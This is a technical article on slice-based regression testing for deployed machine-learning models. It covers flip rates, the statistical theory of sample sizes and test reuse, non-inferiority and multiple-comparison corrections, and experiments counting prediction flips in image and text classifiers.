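# Regression tests built from data slices for deployed machine-learning models

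## What a regression test on a data slice is

A regression test on a data slice checks that a new version of a machine-learning model has not become worse at one part of its work. "Regression" here has its software-engineering meaning, that something works worse after an update than it did before, and is unrelated to the statistical method. Programmers have long rerun old tests after every change to ordinary software. Models need a different form of this practice because nobody expects a model to be right every time, and because the usual measure of its quality, an average over a large test set, can rise while the model gets worse for some of the people who depend on it. *The ML Test Score*, a checklist for production models by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, gives the example of a model whose global accuracy improves by 1% while its accuracy for one country drops by 50%.

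### The basic terms

A slice is a subset of examples selected by a rule, such as all requests in Portuguese, all customers on a business plan, or all photographs taken at night. The rule must also work on new data, and it matters more than the list of examples because a team can use it to collect new members of the slice later. The current model is the version now in use, and the candidate model is the version proposed to replace it. A slice test scores the candidate on one slice and fails if the score is below a baseline by more than a set amount, called the tolerance. The suite is the set of slice tests that a team runs on every update.

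Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, put the requirement into one line. Let D_s be the candidate's expected score on slice s minus the current model's expected score on the same slice, and let ε_s be the tolerance for that slice, zero or larger. The candidate is acceptable if

D_s ≥ −ε_s for every slice s.

Each slice has its own tolerance, so a team can accept a loss of two points on film reviews and none on drug doses. The team sets these tolerances before it looks at any results. One failing slice is enough to block the candidate, however much the candidate improves on the others. The scores in the condition are expectations over everything the slice could contain, but a real test has only a sample. How large that sample must be is a separate statistical question.

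The baseline is usually the current model's score on the same examples, but it can also be a fixed number. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluation tool in which users save a slice as a filter and attach an expectation to it, such as accuracy above 70%. With either baseline, a slice can get much worse without failing a test. If the baseline is the current model's score, small permitted losses add up, as Zhang and colleagues point out. At a tolerance of two points, five releases in a row can lower a slice's score by ten points. If the baseline is fixed at 70%, a model that scores 90% today can drop to 71%. A team can use both baselines, but it also needs a test on the average score, because a candidate that loses a little on every slice, within tolerance, passes every slice test and is still a worse model.

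### What triggers a run

In conventional software, an edit to the source code triggers regression tests, and tools can trace which tests the edit could affect and run only those. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that this method fails for a retrained model because retraining makes no source edit that static analysis can read, and the change in behaviour does not appear in any dependency graph. New weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could in principle affect every test, so the safe default is to run the whole suite.

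New weights are only one trigger. For systems built on large language models, *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) also lists changes to the prompts, the text-generation settings, the ordinary code around the model, and external tools and filters. Much of this is serving software, the layer that feeds inputs to the model and passes its outputs on. Data can change too. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) describes assistants that look up documents before they answer. Revising those documents can change the answers even if the application's code stays the same.

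Companies that offer models over the internet sometimes update them without announcing it or changing the model's name. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) describes this happening with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A suite that runs only when the team itself changes something will miss such an update, so Anthropic's course material *Continuous evals in CI* recommends running the suite on a schedule as well as on every configuration change.

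### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 10,000 labelled examples, and 300 of them form a slice, such as requests in a less common language. The current model gets 90% right both on the slice and on the rest. The candidate model gets 91% right on the other 9,700 examples but 80% on the slice.

| | Examples | Current model right | Candidate right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | 300 | 270 (90%) | 240 (80%) | −30 |
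| Rest | 9,700 | 8,730 (90%) | 8,827 (91%) | +97 |
| Whole set | 10,000 | 9,000 (90.0%) | 9,067 (90.7%) | +67 |

The aggregate score, one metric averaged over the whole test set, rises from 90.0% to 90.7%. A team that looked only at this score would release the candidate, but wrong answers would double from one in ten to one in five for people whose requests fall in the slice. A slice test with a tolerance of two percentage points fails the candidate because its score on the slice is 80%, below the minimum of 88%.

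The slice makes up 3% of the test set, so each point lost there lowers the aggregate by 0.03 points, while each point gained on the rest raises it by 0.97. With a one-point gain on the rest, accuracy on the slice could fall by 32 points, to about 58%, without lowering the aggregate. If the slice were 1% of the test set, the same gain would raise the aggregate even if the candidate got every example in the slice wrong.

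### Positive and negative flips

The scores in the table are net figures. They do not show how many individual answers changed. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the terms for this in work on image classifiers. A negative flip is an example that the current model gets right and the candidate gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Over N test examples, the negative flip rate is

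NFR = (number of examples where the current model is right and the candidate is wrong) / N,

and the positive flip rate, PFR, has the positive flips on top instead. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, carried the same measure over to text classifiers.

The two rates have an exact relation to accuracy. Every test example falls into one of four groups: both models right (a examples), a negative flip (b), a positive flip (c), or both models wrong (d). The current model's accuracy is (a + b)/N and the candidate's is (a + c)/N. Subtracting the one from the other leaves

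change in accuracy = c/N − b/N = PFR − NFR.

So accuracy determines the difference between the two flip rates but not the size of either. On the slice in the worked example, the candidate gets 30 fewer answers right than the current model, so it has at least 30 negative flips. The current model got only 30 examples wrong there, so the candidate can have at most 30 positive flips and therefore at most 60 negative ones. This puts the negative flip rate on the slice between 10% and 20%. Over the whole test set, the number of negative flips could be anywhere from 30 to 933, the total number of answers the candidate gets wrong. Two candidates with the same 90.7% accuracy could differ thirtyfold in how many of the current model's correct answers they get wrong.

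That matters because people and programs adapt to what a model already does well. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that any such break can disrupt the processing steps after the model, even when average performance has improved.

Published rates do not all use the same denominator. Yan and colleagues divide by the total number of examples, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number the old model got right. Thirty negative flips on the slice give a rate of 10% by Yan and colleagues' definition (30 of 300) and 11.1% by Sheng and Lu's (30 of 270). The gap widens as the old model gets less accurate, and the identity above holds only with N as the denominator.

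### Single predictions, slices and the whole set

The most literal way to apply software testing to a model would be to make every example that the current model gets right a separate test, so that each negative flip is a failure. Such tests fail far too often. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one copy with the other produces a negative flip rate of 5.2%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is 520 failed tests for an update that left accuracy unchanged. Xie and colleagues also found negative flips in text classifiers when they changed only the random seed. An engineer working on a chatbot told Cabrera and colleagues that, with a growing test set and a limit of fewer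 than five failures, it became "super hard to make progress".

A single test on the whole set has the opposite fault, and it passes the candidate in the worked example. Even when it fails, it helps developers little, because an overall drop does not identify which behaviours the change affected, as Muse and colleagues observe.

Slices fall between the two. Averaging over 300 examples lets scattered flips in both directions cancel but still shows a ten-point drop, which is broadly why Ma and colleagues argued for testing at slice level. Someone has to choose the slices, though, and a badly chosen one can hide a regression just as the whole set can. If a slice called "billing questions" mixes refunds with tax forms, a gain on refunds can cover a loss on tax forms. Muse and colleagues therefore ask that the examples in a slice be related in meaning and that the system perform consistently on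 them. A slice test also doesn't protect any single prediction, because twenty negative flips and twenty positive ones leave the slice score unchanged.

For a few inputs that is unacceptable. In *Model Quality 2*, a university lecture on testing models, Kaestner recommends a separate test set for important inputs, such as "call mom" to a voice assistant, on which the team expects very high accuracy. This set is the closest thing a model has to an ordinary unit test, and it works because it contains only inputs the team would be embarrassed to get wrong.

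### Where slices come from

The easiest slices to build use metadata, the attributes already recorded with each example. Breck and colleagues suggest slicing users by country or frequency of use, and films by genre. But the attribute that matters may not be recorded. Cabrera and colleagues worked with a researcher who was auditing a breast-cancer detector on images stripped of nearly all patient information. The researcher had to compute new attributes from the pixels before finding that the model did significantly worse on denser tissue.

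Hand-written rules can define slices that the metadata doesn't identify. To test whether a sentiment classifier handles negation, Kaestner suggests collecting the test sentences that contain "not". Such rules come from product requirements, domain experts and knowledge of the subject. They are easy to read and apply to new data, but they are approximate (a search for "not" misses "never" and "hardly"), and they cover only the cases someone thought of.

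Writing tests from past failures takes less imagination. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and, once a product is live, to look for failures in the bug tracker and the support queue. Anthropic expects nearly all tests in a regression suite to pass, whereas a suite that measures new abilities should start with a low pass rate. A suite built from past failures guards against the return of known faults, but an update may well introduce a different kind. To turn a single complaint into a slice, someone has to work out what the failing input has in common with others and write that down as a rule.

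In automatic search, an algorithm looks for groups of examples with unusually many errors. *FreaAI* (2021), for instance, describes its slices as ranges or single values of recorded attributes, which keeps them readable, and acknowledges that it may not find every weak slice. Every other source of slices can miss some too, and the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues derive for a release procedure expressly excludes undiscovered slices.

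### Where examples come from

A rule defines a slice, but the test also needs examples with known right answers. For open-ended output such as a summary, it instead needs a grader, which is a person or another model that judges whether the answer is acceptable.

Most suites start from held-out data, labelled examples that the team kept out of training. These examples are readily available and give the same test every time, but they reflect the world as it was when they were collected. Kaestner cites face recognition during the pandemic and new patterns in credit-card fraud as cases where the data changed. A suite that no longer matches real use creates what Anthropic calls "false confidence".

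Labelled production samples, taken from the inputs that the live model receives, fix the mismatch. Sheng and Lu note that right answers are often unavailable once a model is deployed, so people have to supply them. If a slice makes up 3% of traffic, a team that samples at random must label about 10,000 inputs to get 300 from the slice. If the slice's rule needs only the input, the team can apply the rule first and label just the 300 inputs it selects.

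For some tasks, the correct answer eventually becomes known without anyone labelling the data. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower repaid. But these outcomes may arrive months after the model update whose problems they would have revealed. They are also systematically incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

User reports reveal problems the team had not anticipated. Anthropic describes them as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe failures, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how common a fault is. They are also hard to turn into tests. Cabrera and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, 12 of whom worked in teams where customer-service staff passed complaints on to engineers. The complaints were mostly one-off cases and broad descriptions, and these 12 found them difficult to reproduce.

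### Slice tests and alarms for changed inputs

Many teams also run a monitor that raises an alarm when incoming data stop resembling earlier data, such as when messages get longer, a new language appears, or empty fields suddenly become more common. The monitor compares only inputs, so it needs no correct answers and is practical to run continuously. A slice test checks the model's answers against correct ones, and neither check can replace the other.

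An input alarm responds only to covariate shift, a change in which inputs arrive. It does not detect outcome shift alone, a change in the right answer for a given input, as when a company alters its refund policy and customers go on asking the same questions. (Zhou uses the common names data drift and concept drift.) The alarm also does not go off when a team installs the candidate from the worked example, because the traffic is the same as the day before and only the answers have become worse.

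An alarm can also go off when no score on any slice has changed. Suppose the slice grows from 3% of traffic to 10%. Both models score the same on it as before, but their average accuracies change. The candidate is 10 points worse on the slice and 1 point better on the rest of the traffic, so when the slice's share of traffic is w, the candidate's lead in average accuracy is (1 − w) × 1 − w × 10 = 1 − 11w points. The lead reaches zero at a share of one eleventh, or about 9%. Above that share, the candidate the team chose for its higher average accuracy is less accurate on average than the other model. The slice test would have rejected it at any share. The slice test can detect outcome shift only if someone has relabelled the examples since the change. Otherwise, a model that repeats last year's refund policy still passes on the old labels.

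## Statistical theory: how many examples a slice needs and how often it can be reused

A slice test scores only a sample, so it can fail a harmless candidate (a false alarm) or pass a harmful one (a missed regression). Statistical theory relates the rates of both errors to the number of examples. The theory applies to any kind of model, but its conclusions depend on how the team drew the examples and what it did with earlier test results.

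### Labels for one accuracy score

Take one model and one slice, with n independently drawn examples that the team scores 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that the measured accuracy overshoots the true accuracy by ε or more:

P(measured − true ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of error that the team accepts, and solving for n gives

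n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the measurement error, not the tolerance ε_s for a drop on the slice. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula in a system that automatically tests every new version of a model. For an error of one percentage point and δ = 0.0001, ln(10,000) is 9.21 and 2ε² is 0.0002, so the test needs 46,052 labels to guard against a measurement that is too high. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) uses ln(2/δ) to guard against errors in both directions, which raises the number to 49,517.

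The number of labels needed depends much more on the error ε than on δ. Halving ε quadruples the number, while making δ ten times smaller adds only 11,513 labels. The 300-example slice in the worked example measures one model's accuracy to within 7.1 points at δ = 0.05.

The formula does not depend on the slice's share of traffic, so each slice needs the full n examples. To collect 46,052 examples of a 3% slice by random sampling, a team would have to label about 1.5 million inputs. Oversampling the slice using the rule that defines it avoids this, but the team must then weight each slice by its share of traffic when computing the aggregate score.

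Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. For a model known to be about 90% accurate, the normal approximation gives about 12,400 labels for the same ε and δ, which is still far more than most slices have.

### Using the same examples again

The formula covers one use of the examples. Suppose a team tests H models on the same set and hides the results from the people who build the models. The chance that at least one of the H measurements is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances (the union bound), so dividing δ by H is enough. For 32 models this gives ln(320,000)/0.0002, or 63,381 labels.

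The union bound requires a list of models fixed before anyone looks at the test set, so it no longer applies once developers see the results. A developer whose model fails will change it and try again. The later models then depend on the test set, and some will pass because they happen to suit its examples.

Renggli and colleagues restore the argument by listing every model that could arise. They assume that the developer's next model depends only on the starting model and the passes and failures so far. There is one possible first model, at most two second models (one after a pass, one after a failure), at most four third models, and so on, which makes fewer than 2^H in all. Applying the union bound to the whole list replaces δ by δ/2^H:

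n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

With H = 32, the result is 156,955 labels. The exponential is inside a logarithm, so each further update adds only 3,466 labels. Drawing a new set for each of the 32 updates would require about two million labels.

| Largest error ε | One model | 32 models, results hidden | 32 models, each pass or fail revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 461 | 634 | 1,570 |
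| 5 points | 1,842 | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| 2.5 points | 7,368 | 10,141 | 25,113 |
| 1 point | 46,052 | 63,381 | 156,955 |

The system counts how many times each test set is used. When the count reaches the agreed number, the system raises an alarm so that the team can supply a new set, and developers can have the old one for their own experiments. Another mode needs fewer labels. In this mode, developers see the results, but the set is retired at the first pass. Until then every result has been a failure, so there are only H possible models and 63,381 labels are enough. A regression suite that nearly always passes would use up a set at almost every release this way, so retiring the set at the first failure instead suits it better.

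A slice suite also gives developers more than one pass or fail result per update. With 50 slices, each update has 2^50 possible patterns of results, and by the same counting argument, 32 updates require about 5.6 million labels per slice. Showing developers only whether the whole suite passed reduces this to about 177,000, but it hides which slice failed, and they need that information to fix the model.

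These figures describe the worst case, because the analysis treats the developer as an adversary trying to overfit the hidden test set, as Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*. Most developers are not trying to do this, so reuse probably does much less damage in practice, though it still does some. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) studied updates that teams might choose and judge on the same validation data. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates with a better validation score were no better on separate data. That share was 38% to 64% for validation gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

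A sound test can also let a harmful model through if many candidates are tried. Zhang and colleagues simulated a library of 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and released any that passed a test with a 5% error rate. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced that figure to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate development data and testing only that one also keeps the error rate at 5%.

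### When few predictions change

These numbers are for estimating a single accuracy. A regression test measures the difference between two accuracies, and if the team estimates each separately to half a point, the requirement for 32 hidden results rises from 63,381 labels to 267,385. But most updates don't change much, and Renggli and colleagues use this to reduce the number of labels needed.

If the candidate and the current model give the same prediction, that example contributes zero to the difference, whatever the right answer is. When at most a share p of predictions change, the difference has a variance of at most p. Bennett's inequality, which refines Hoeffding's for quantities with small variance, then gives a much smaller n. With p = 10%, one-point error and δ = 0.0001, the system needs 29,000 labels for 32 hidden results and 67,000 for 32 revealed ones.

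Checking that p is small takes no labels, since the team only has to run both models and compare their predictions. The team can then label just the examples on which the models differ. For one update, that means running about 21,900 inputs through both models and labelling the 2,188 whose predictions changed. At five seconds each, the labelling takes three hours, according to the paper.

This is a good way to test a classifier on a rare slice, because unlabelled members of the slice are usually much easier to get than labelled ones. It works poorly for generated text, because two versions of a language model seldom write the same summary, so nearly every answer counts as changed and has to be graded.

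### Comparing two models on the same examples

The flips can do more than save labels. Since both models answer the same questions, examples that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which model is better. If the models are equally good, each flip is as likely to be positive as negative, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the flips are too lopsided for that. With b negative and c positive flips,

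z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose the slice in the worked example has 42 negative and 12 positive flips, a net loss of 30 correct answers out of 300. The paired test gives z = 30/√54, about 4.1, and chance alone would produce an imbalance this large less than once in 10,000 updates. An unpaired test, which treats the two accuracies (90% and 80%) as if they came from separate samples, gives a z of only about 3.4 and would need roughly 40% more examples to match the paired test.

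The same ten-point drop would give z = 5.5 with 30 negative flips and no positive ones, and z = 3.2 with 60 negative and 30 positive. A drop of a given size is therefore harder to detect when the candidate flips more answers.

With 30 examples instead of 300, a ten-point drop might consist of four negative flips and one positive. The normal approximation behind z is poor for so few flips, but the p-value can be calculated exactly. Five fair coin tosses give four or more heads with probability 6/32, and doubling that to count imbalances in either direction gives a p-value of 0.375. Even five negative flips out of five would give 0.0625, so a two-sided test at the 5% level cannot fail the candidate with only five flips.

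Pairing saves the most examples when the two versions are closely related. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied an exact one-sided McNemar test to compressed language models. In a case they regard as typical, with accuracy near 50% and 10% of answers switching between right and wrong, the paired variance is a fifth of the unpaired variance. On 25,282 benchmark questions, they found that the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002) after some of its intermediate results were stored at lower precision. Anyone using a rule of thumb that ignores drops below two points would have missed this one.

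They also prove that removing examples on which the models agree leaves the strength of the evidence unchanged, and recommend dropping examples that are unlikely to flip. They looked for such examples by running the original model ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 questions. The score never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions kept 86% of one compressed model's flips and 89% of another's. This shortcut is riskier for a regression suite than these figures suggest, because the questions a model always gets right are also the ones users rely on most, and retraining can change behaviour more than compression does.

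### A drop that nobody detected

Many release rules block a candidate only if a statistical test finds a significant drop. This wrongly puts the burden of proof on showing a regression, because a small slice seldom gives a significant result even when performance has dropped. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant result is consistent with both equal performance and too little data.

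If a slice of 300 examples has 12 negative and 9 positive flips, the observed drop is one point and z is 0.65, which is far from significant. But the standard error of the difference is √21/300, or 1.5 points, so the true drop could plausibly be 3.5 points. If the tolerance is two points, the data do not support releasing this candidate.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the candidate is worse than the tolerance allows, and passes it only if the data rule this out. In practice the team computes a lower confidence bound for the change, here

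observed change − 1.645 × standard error,

and passes the slice if the bound is above −ε_s. (The factor 1.645 gives a 5% error rate.) In the example the bound is −3.5 points, and the slice fails.

The difference between the two rules can be very large. Zhang and colleagues consider a candidate with a true drop of 20 points, a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10 points, which is about what 30 examples with 30% flips would give. A team that releases unless it detects harm would release this candidate 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time for a team that uses a non-inferiority test.

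What non-inferiority costs is good candidates. A candidate exactly as accurate as the current model, with 7% flips on 300 examples, passes at a two-point tolerance only about 37% of the time. A planning formula shows how many examples would be enough:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² f / m².

Here f is the share of answers that flip, and m is the distance between the candidate's true change and the failing line at −ε_s. For a 5% chance of passing a candidate right at the line and an 80% chance of passing a good one, (z_α + z_β)² is 6.18. If the good candidate is exactly as accurate as the current model, m equals the tolerance, and the slice needs approximately this many examples:

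| Share of answers that flip | Tolerance 1 point | Tolerance 2 points | Tolerance 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,091 | 773 | 124 |
| 10% | 6,183 | 1,546 | 247 |
| 20% | 12,365 | 3,091 | 495 |

A slice of a few hundred examples can therefore support a tolerance of about five points, while a one-point tolerance needs thousands. These numbers depend on the normal approximation, which is rough in the top right corner, where the team would see about six flips. Guarantees that don't rely on the approximation need more examples. Using Hoeffding's inequality, Zhang and colleagues calculate that each slice needs 6,658 examples to bring the uncertainty under three points. When they tried their procedure on a small public set of handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 examples per class, no candidate passed in any run, including several that were more accurate on average.

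A tolerance should depend on the harm that a drop would do, though the table makes it easy to choose whatever tolerance the data can support. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that choose between actions, two points was the smallest margin that the paired data could show, but the paper advises a smaller one where a wrong action would do serious harm. If the data cannot support the tolerance a team needs, the team should collect more examples or keep the current model.

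### Many slices at once

If the model's performance has not changed on any slice and a team runs 50 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. On average, 2.5 slices fail at every update, and developers soon learn to ignore the failures.

Three standard corrections make each test stricter. Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 slices, each p-value must be no higher than 0.05/50 = 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but sorts the p-values first. It compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), one of four McNemar p-values rises from 0.035 to 0.104 after Holm's correction and is no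 longer significant.

False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, usually with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. This method sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/50, and raises an alarm for the k slices with the smallest p-values.

To see the price of each correction, suppose that 10 of the 50 slices have really got worse, each by enough to produce a z of 3 on average. For 300 examples with 10% flips, this is a drop of about 5.5 points. The approximate results are:

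| Rule | Regressions found, of 10 | Regressions missed | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Bonferroni | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.04 |
| Holm | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.04 |
| False-discovery control at 5% | 7.1 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

Bonferroni's correction misses more than half the regressions and needs 2.5 times as many examples as an uncorrected test to detect a given drop equally reliably. Holm's correction never detects fewer regressions than Bonferroni's, but it detects few more unless a large share of the slices fail. False-discovery control does well here because many slices have regressed. If only one had, it would miss that slice about as often as Bonferroni's correction does. At a release gate, a false alarm takes up an hour of an engineer's time, while a missed regression reaches users, so it is often better to leave the first test uncorrected and retest the failing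 slices on fresh examples.

All this applies to tests that raise an alarm when they detect harm. Non-inferiority tests need no correction if the team releases a candidate only when every slice passes. A harmful candidate has at least one harmful slice, and that slice has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many others there are. Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of confusing the two cases, using 512 examples per slice and a candidate with one slice that had dropped by 2.2 points against a tolerance of two. Under the rule "release unless we detect harm", the harmful candidate was released in 92.7% of trials with a single slice. With 32 slices and Bonferroni's correction, the release rate was 99.7%, because the correction made harm harder to detect. With non-inferiority tests, the rate was below 3% for both numbers of slices.

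Every added slice makes a good candidate less likely to pass them all. In a simulation, a candidate that was one point better on every slice passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per slice, it almost always passed. The simulated score differences vary about as much as they would if 4% of answers flipped between right and wrong, so a candidate that changes more answers would need more examples.

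Slices usually overlap. A Portuguese request from a business customer belongs to two slices, and a fault in one can make both tests fail. Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections and the every-slice-must-pass rule remain valid under any overlap, although the two corrections become stricter than necessary. Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid if scores on different slices tend to rise and fall together, but not under every kind of dependence.

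Kübler and colleagues combine evidence across benchmarks in three ways, by pooling all the flips, by simulating how large the worst drop would be by chance, and by merging the p-values with Fisher's method. Pooling is best when a fault affects every benchmark, and the worst-drop test is best when it affects only one. Fisher's method requires independent samples, so it is unsuitable for overlapping slices. A team can adapt the worst-drop test to such slices by randomly choosing, for each example, whether to swap the two models' scores, then recomputing every slice, recording the largest drop, and repeating the process thousands of times. An example in two slices is swapped in both, so the simulated drops account for the overlap.

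Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 15%. This weakens their most striking result, that they can detect a drop of 0.3 points with 20,282 questions. The three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, all above the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.017 for three tests.

### Examples that resemble one another

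Every formula so far assumes independent examples. Production examples rarely are independent, since one customer may send twenty similar messages or one template may generate a hundred test cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for related questions tripled the standard error, so the 9,622 questions measured accuracy only about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones would.

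If each customer's messages succeed or fail together, a slice with 300 messages from 12 customers is closer to 12 examples than to 300. The analysis should therefore treat the customer as the unit, or the passage or template where examples are grouped that way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for instance, estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a non-inferiority test for such grouped data. No test can make up for the lack of variety in a slice with too few groups.

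### Answers that change from run to run

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero does not entirely prevent this. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Moving the model to different hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%. They trace these flips to rounding errors. Some negative flips therefore appear even when nothing has been updated.

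The total variance of a score is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between examples + average variance within an example.

The first part exists because some questions are harder than others, and only more examples reduce its effect. The second comes from the model's own randomness, and the team can shrink it by asking each question K times and averaging. In the planning formula, the flip rate f contains both parts. Miller's version separates them, replacing f by

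ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B,

where ω² is the variance between examples of the difference in the two models' expected scores, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within an example for each model. In Miller's illustration, with 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and both within-example variances 1/6, going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. No number of repeats would bring it below 6.6.

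Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the two parts of the variance for many pairs of language models and found that the part within examples is usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated samples lowers it to between 2 and 4. For small slices of a language model's work, repeated sampling is therefore often the easiest way to make a comparison more precise. But all of Wang's data come from tasks with a definite right answer, and the analysis does not adjust for related questions.

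Repeated answers to the same question must not count as extra examples. If a model answers 300 questions ten times each, the results are 300 averages, and treating them as 3,000 separate results makes the standard error too small. Lowering the temperature to steady the scores is not a solution, because it can increase the variance between examples and tests a setting that users may never see. Miller shows that it can triple this variance for true-or-false questions, since a question the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong.

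Comparing the current model with itself checks the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test on two samples from one model. If a suite designed for a 5% error rate fails more than about 5% of these comparisons, either the standard errors are too small or the examples are not independent.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

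Scoring open-ended output requires a grader. Human graders are expensive, and language models are cheap but make mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that a small human-labelled set gives noisy estimates and a large machine-labelled set gives biased ones.

Prediction-powered inference uses both. The machine grades all N outputs, people grade n of them, and the estimate is

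average machine grade on N outputs + average of (human grade − machine grade) on n outputs.

The second term removes the machine's bias. If N is much larger than n, the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of the difference between human and machine grades, divided by n. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a slice, people grade 300 outputs and a machine grades 10,000. If the two agree on 95% of outputs and the machine wrongly passes outputs as often as it wrongly fails them, the combined estimate is as precise as one based on about 510 human labels alone.

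When machine grades agree poorly with human labels, combining the two gives a worse estimate than using the human labels alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 was asked which of two chatbot answers was better, and its choice matched people's 68% of the time. That paper trains a classifier to predict where the two will agree. PPI++, an extension of prediction-powered inference summarised in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), adjusts the weight given to the machine grades so that inaccurate grades do little harm to the estimate.

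The gain is smaller for regression tests than for single scores, because a regression test measures the difference between two models, and the variance of that difference is roughly the flip rate. If the machine errs on 5% of each model's answers and the errors are unrelated, they add about 0.10 to this variance, as much as a flip rate of 10% produces, and correcting for them then cancels the whole gain.

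Each slice needs its own correction, estimated from enough human labels to measure the machine grader's bias in that slice. A grader may be lenient in English and harsh in Portuguese, and an average correction would leave an error in both slices.

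## Controlled experiments: which predictions break when a model is updated

The number of examples a slice needs depends on how many answers an update flips. In controlled experiments, researchers count these flips by running the old and new models on the same labelled examples and comparing their answers one by one. Because the inputs and correct answers stay the same, any differences come from the models and not from a change in traffic.

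### Flip rates on images and text

Yan and colleagues began this line of work in 2020 with image classifiers. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small network, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, changing only the random starting point. Both copies got about 70% of the test images right, but 6.4% of the images were negative flips, which the first copy got right and the second got wrong. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 4.4 points but still gave 4.9% negative flips. Positive flips must then have been 9.3%, or about two images corrected for every new error.

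Xie and colleagues did the same for text a year later. They trained BERT-base, an early language model, on the classification tasks in the GLUE benchmark. Then they trained it again with a new random seed or trained a different model on the same data. The table gives some results from both studies, with negative flips as a share of all examples.

| Update | Test data | Accuracy | Negative flips |
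|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, new seed | ImageNet | 69.8% → 69.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 69.8% → 74.2% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 69.8% → 77.1% | 4.0% |
| BERT-base, new seed | Paraphrases (MRPC) | 86.0% → 86.0% | 4.2% |
| BERT-base, new seed | Entailment (RTE) | 67.2% → 63.2% | 11.4% |
| BERT-base to BERT-large | Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.8% → 91.1% | 2.8% |
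| BERT-base to ALBERT | Grammaticality (CoLA) | 82.8% → 76.5% | 10.7% |

Flips are this common because training minimises average error, and many different sets of weights reach nearly the same average while making different mistakes. The mistakes still overlap a good deal. If the two copies of ResNet-18 had made mistakes independently, negative flips would have affected 69.8% × 30.3%, or 21%, of the images. The measured rate is less than a third of that, presumably because both copies were trained on the same photographs.

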